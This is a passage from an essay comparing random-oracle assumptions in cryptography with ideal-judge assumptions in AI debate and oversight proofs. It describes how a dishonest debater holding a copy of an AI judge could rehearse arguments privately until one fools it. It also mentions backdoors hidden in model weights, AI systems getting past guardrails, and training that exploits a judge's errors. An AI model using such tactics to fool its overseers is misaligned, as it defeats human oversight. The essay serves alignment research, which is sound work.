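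The cryptographic record gives some support to both of them. The GKR attack fits Christiano's expectation, since theorists had published contrived protocols with a similar flaw more than twenty years earlier. The gap in the OAEP proof, which went unnoticed for seven years, is closer to what he said might change his mind, although it led to no attack.

### Five conditions

Random oracle proofs have been useful partly because of the conditions in which people use them, and five of these conditions seem to matter most. The entries in this table are inferences from the evidence on both fields, not published findings.

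| Condition | Hash function | Human judge | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof excludes a recognizable class of failures | Yes, generic attacks | Only where someone knows the right answer | Hard to tell without the exact posterior |
| Designers can specify and publish the component | Yes | Only the instructions and the recruitment rules | Yes, but the weights are hard to interpret |
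| Outsiders can attack it repeatedly before much depends on it | Yes, cheaply | Slowly and at a cost | Yes, if the developer gives them access |
| Engineers can replace it after a failure | Usually | Yes, but they must also retrain the model | Yes, if they notice the failure in time |
| Nothing in the system adapts to its flaws | Usually true | False if training rewards the judge's approval | False if an agent trains against it |

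Failures are easier to recognize and diagnose in cryptography than in alignment. Anyone can confirm a forged signature by running the verifier, and an analyst can then ask whether the same attack would work with a random oracle. When a debate ends in the wrong verdict, the analyst can similarly ask whether a person gave a wrong answer at the final step. If so, the ideal judge was a bad assumption. Otherwise, the fault is in the protocol or the training. But researchers want to use debate for questions that nobody can answer directly, so they may not find out that the verdict was wrong. With a predictor, the harm may be obvious but its cause unclear, because no one can compute the exact posterior for comparison.

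**Publishing the component.** The code of SHA-256 lets analysts study the function, and it also makes the attacks of 1998 and 2025 possible. A human judge has no code, so those attacks have no direct counterpart. However, the 2023 debate theorem needs an honest debater who can predict the judge's answers, and a dishonest debater with the same skill can rehearse. If the judge is an AI model and the debater has a copy, it can test arguments in private, much as a Fiat-Shamir forger tries commitments. Suppose each bad argument has an independent one in 1,000 chance of fooling the judge. A debater that tries 1,000 of them finds at least one that works with probability

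1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The theorem doesn't count this as a danger, because it treats the judge's answers as correct.

The absence of code also limits what a single prover can do. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), earlier work has ruled out short proofs, in general, about computations that query a random oracle, even when the prover and verifier interact and the proof only has to resist efficient cheaters. One workaround is to trust someone to sign each of the oracle's answers. For human judgements, an organization that employs raters could do this, but its signature would show only that a rater gave the answer, not that the answer is right. The prover would also need a real answer to every question, whereas in debate it can predict most of them.

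Publishing a trained predictor's weights helps outsiders examine it less than publishing SHA-256 does. Aaronson expects that, in the worst case, someone could cryptographically hide some facts about a network's behaviour from anyone who reads its weights. He cites a 2022 paper in which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argue that backdoors can be hidden this way in certain kinds of model, though other researchers have pointed out technical problems with the paper.

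Cryptographers often attack weakened versions of a design to see how much margin the full version has. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Matthew Green discusses a recent example, an improved attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds. The nearest equivalent in alignment is experiments that pair a strong debater with a weak judge. But alignment has no agreed scale, comparable to a cipher's number of rounds, for measuring how far a weak AI judge is from a careful person.

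Green has also started to estimate how many hours people have spent attacking the problems behind public-key encryption. In *New website* he calls the survey a work in progress with debatable methods. A similar figure for human judges would be harder to interpret, because each study recruits different people and asks them different questions. If a judge made no errors on two million random queries, roughly the number Christiano thought ten people could write in a year, we could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such queries was below about 1.5 in a million. We would still know little about its error rate on queries that a debater had learned to construct.

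People disagree about how much weight failed attacks deserve. A participant in the online discussion *Show me what you've broken* argued that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result available for a cipher, but that researchers can say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. Another replied that cryptography begins with understanding how to break systems. Both points apply to proofs with ideal components. A theorem can cover the protocol, but evidence for the component inside it comes largely from attempts to break it, much as it does for a cipher.

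A flawed hash function is usually easier to replace than flawed human raters. When SHA-1 became too weak for signatures, engineers could keep the same protocols and change the hash function. A developer who hires better raters still has a model that learned from the old raters' mistakes. If nearly everybody makes the same mistake, better raters may not exist. Cryptographers also lose this advantage when an attack works with every hash function, as the GKR attack does, but they can still change the protocol before most users are harmed. An AI system that has got past its guardrail may already have done irreversible damage.

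**Adaptation** seems to be the largest difference. SHA-256 is fixed, and nothing inside an ordinary signature program looks for weaknesses in the hash. In debate training, every update can move the model towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. For example, the unrestricted critic trained by Kenton and colleagues wrote longer and longer objections. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, describes a similar problem in both computer security and AI safety. Attackers look creatively for any flaw in a defence, and an AI system smarter than its designers may optimize in ways they did not foresee.

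But an AI developer has some control over this pressure, whereas the designer of a hash function can't decide whether attackers exist. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, based on a keynote by Geoffrey Irving in October 2025, calls the two possibilities "Adversaria", where alignment is a security problem, and "Basinland", where it is a search for training that settles into good behaviour. Nobody knows which describes our situation, and the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems. Christiano's doubt about the analogy is therefore reasonable for a predictor that is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers, but much less convincing for a debater whose reward depends on a fallible judge.

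### Repairs with a counterpart in alignment

Cryptographers can sometimes replace a random oracle with a named assumption, such as correlation intractability for a particular relation. The proof for prover-estimator debate similarly relies on a stability condition, which requires that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. But a hash assumption is about the component, so testing one function is useful to everyone who relies on that assumption. Stability is a property of the argument for a single question, so it has to hold again for each new question. If the hash assumption fails, someone may be able to prove a false statement, whereas an unstable argument only makes the protocol reject a correct answer.

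Assuming stability also leaves the judge ideal, since the final human answers still count as right. Irving's proposal to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions is closer to a hash assumption, because it is a claim about the judge. Its weakness is that ε depends on which questions people are asked, while a hash assumption covers any input an efficient attacker can find.

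*How to Avoid Debate* uses a related condition, robustness, which roughly means that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers doesn't change the result. The paper leaves open which realistic tasks are robust. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a protocol that relies on this condition, using majority votes over partial views of an image. It used 50 images selected because their computations were robust enough, and the views were chosen at random instead of by a debater. The verifier could also have estimated the result of such a simple vote by sampling views without a prover. The paper acknowledges these limits. The experiment shows that the protocol can run, but gives little information about how often the assumption holds.

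Indifferentiability, the criterion for building a large ideal object from a smaller one, has a partial counterpart in bounds on how a judge's errors spread. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often the check in each round passes a false claim and how often the person botches the check. If these rates are 5 and 2 per cent, a false claim survives one round at most 7 per cent of the time. If that limit holds in every round whatever happened before, the claim survives three rounds at most about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a single confusion makes the person botch all three checks, and a botched check passes the claim, the survival rate is at least 2 per cent.

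As with indifferentiability, a small error in a part gives a limit on the error of the whole. For the sponge construction, a theorem limits the distinguishing advantage of every attacker with a given number of queries, as long as the permutation is ideal. In alignment, however, each application has to supply its own human error rates. Rates measured on ordinary questions may be far lower than the rates on questions chosen by an opponent.

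### What to report about an ideal component

Some alignment researchers already organize their work around explicit assumptions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what debate would need in order to support a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system won't cause serious harm. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* proposes turning each assumption into a precise theoretical statement or a clean evaluation that researchers can attempt many times. For a proof with an ideal component, the cryptographic record suggests that a paper should answer at least these questions:

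1. Which properties of the ideal component does the proof use?
2. How much error in the real component can the conclusion tolerate?
3. Who chooses the component's inputs, and what do they know about it?
4. What result would count against the idealization?

Without the last question, the claim that the raters behave like an oracle would be as hard to refute as the claim that a particular hash function behaves like a random oracle.

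The 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate is a good test case. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the version in which the oracle answers "yes" with some probability. That version assumes that each probability depends only on the question and that repeated answers are independent. It also assumes an honest debater who can estimate the probabilities and objects when the other side misstates one, because debater A wins if nobody objects. If training produced an opponent that missed A's errors, the protocol would accept false claims even with a perfect judge.

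The tolerance comes from the Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the final result can change when the answer probabilities change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it to control a debater's misstatements, but it also applies to biased raters. If the raters' probability of answering "yes" to every question is within δ of a more careful panel's, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" changes by at most K·δ, where K is the Lipschitz constant. With K = 1, a bias of five percentage points on every question changes that probability by at most five points. With K = 1,000, a bias of a tenth of a point could reverse the result completely without violating the bound. If nearly all the raters are fooled on even one question that the panel gets right, δ is close to 1 and the bound provides no useful guarantee.

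The developer's instructions and the task together determine which questions arise. The theorem holds for any task, but only relative to the answers the raters would give, so it does not protect against a task designed to raise questions that raters get wrong. When the task is to review code written by an AI system, for example, that system has influenced many of the questions, similar to how the prover in the GKR attack chooses the circuit.

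A large enough gap between the raters' answers and the careful panel's would be evidence against the idealization. Suppose K is 10 and the computation ends in "yes" 80 per cent of the time with the panel's answers. If the gap is at most three percentage points on every question, using the raters' answers instead can't bring this below 50 per cent. To look for a larger gap, researchers could train an AI system to write tasks on which the raters go wrong, then put the resulting questions to both groups. If they found a gap above three points, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee that the raters and the panel reach the same verdict. Finding no such gap would support using these raters only to the extent that the AI system had searched hard for one.
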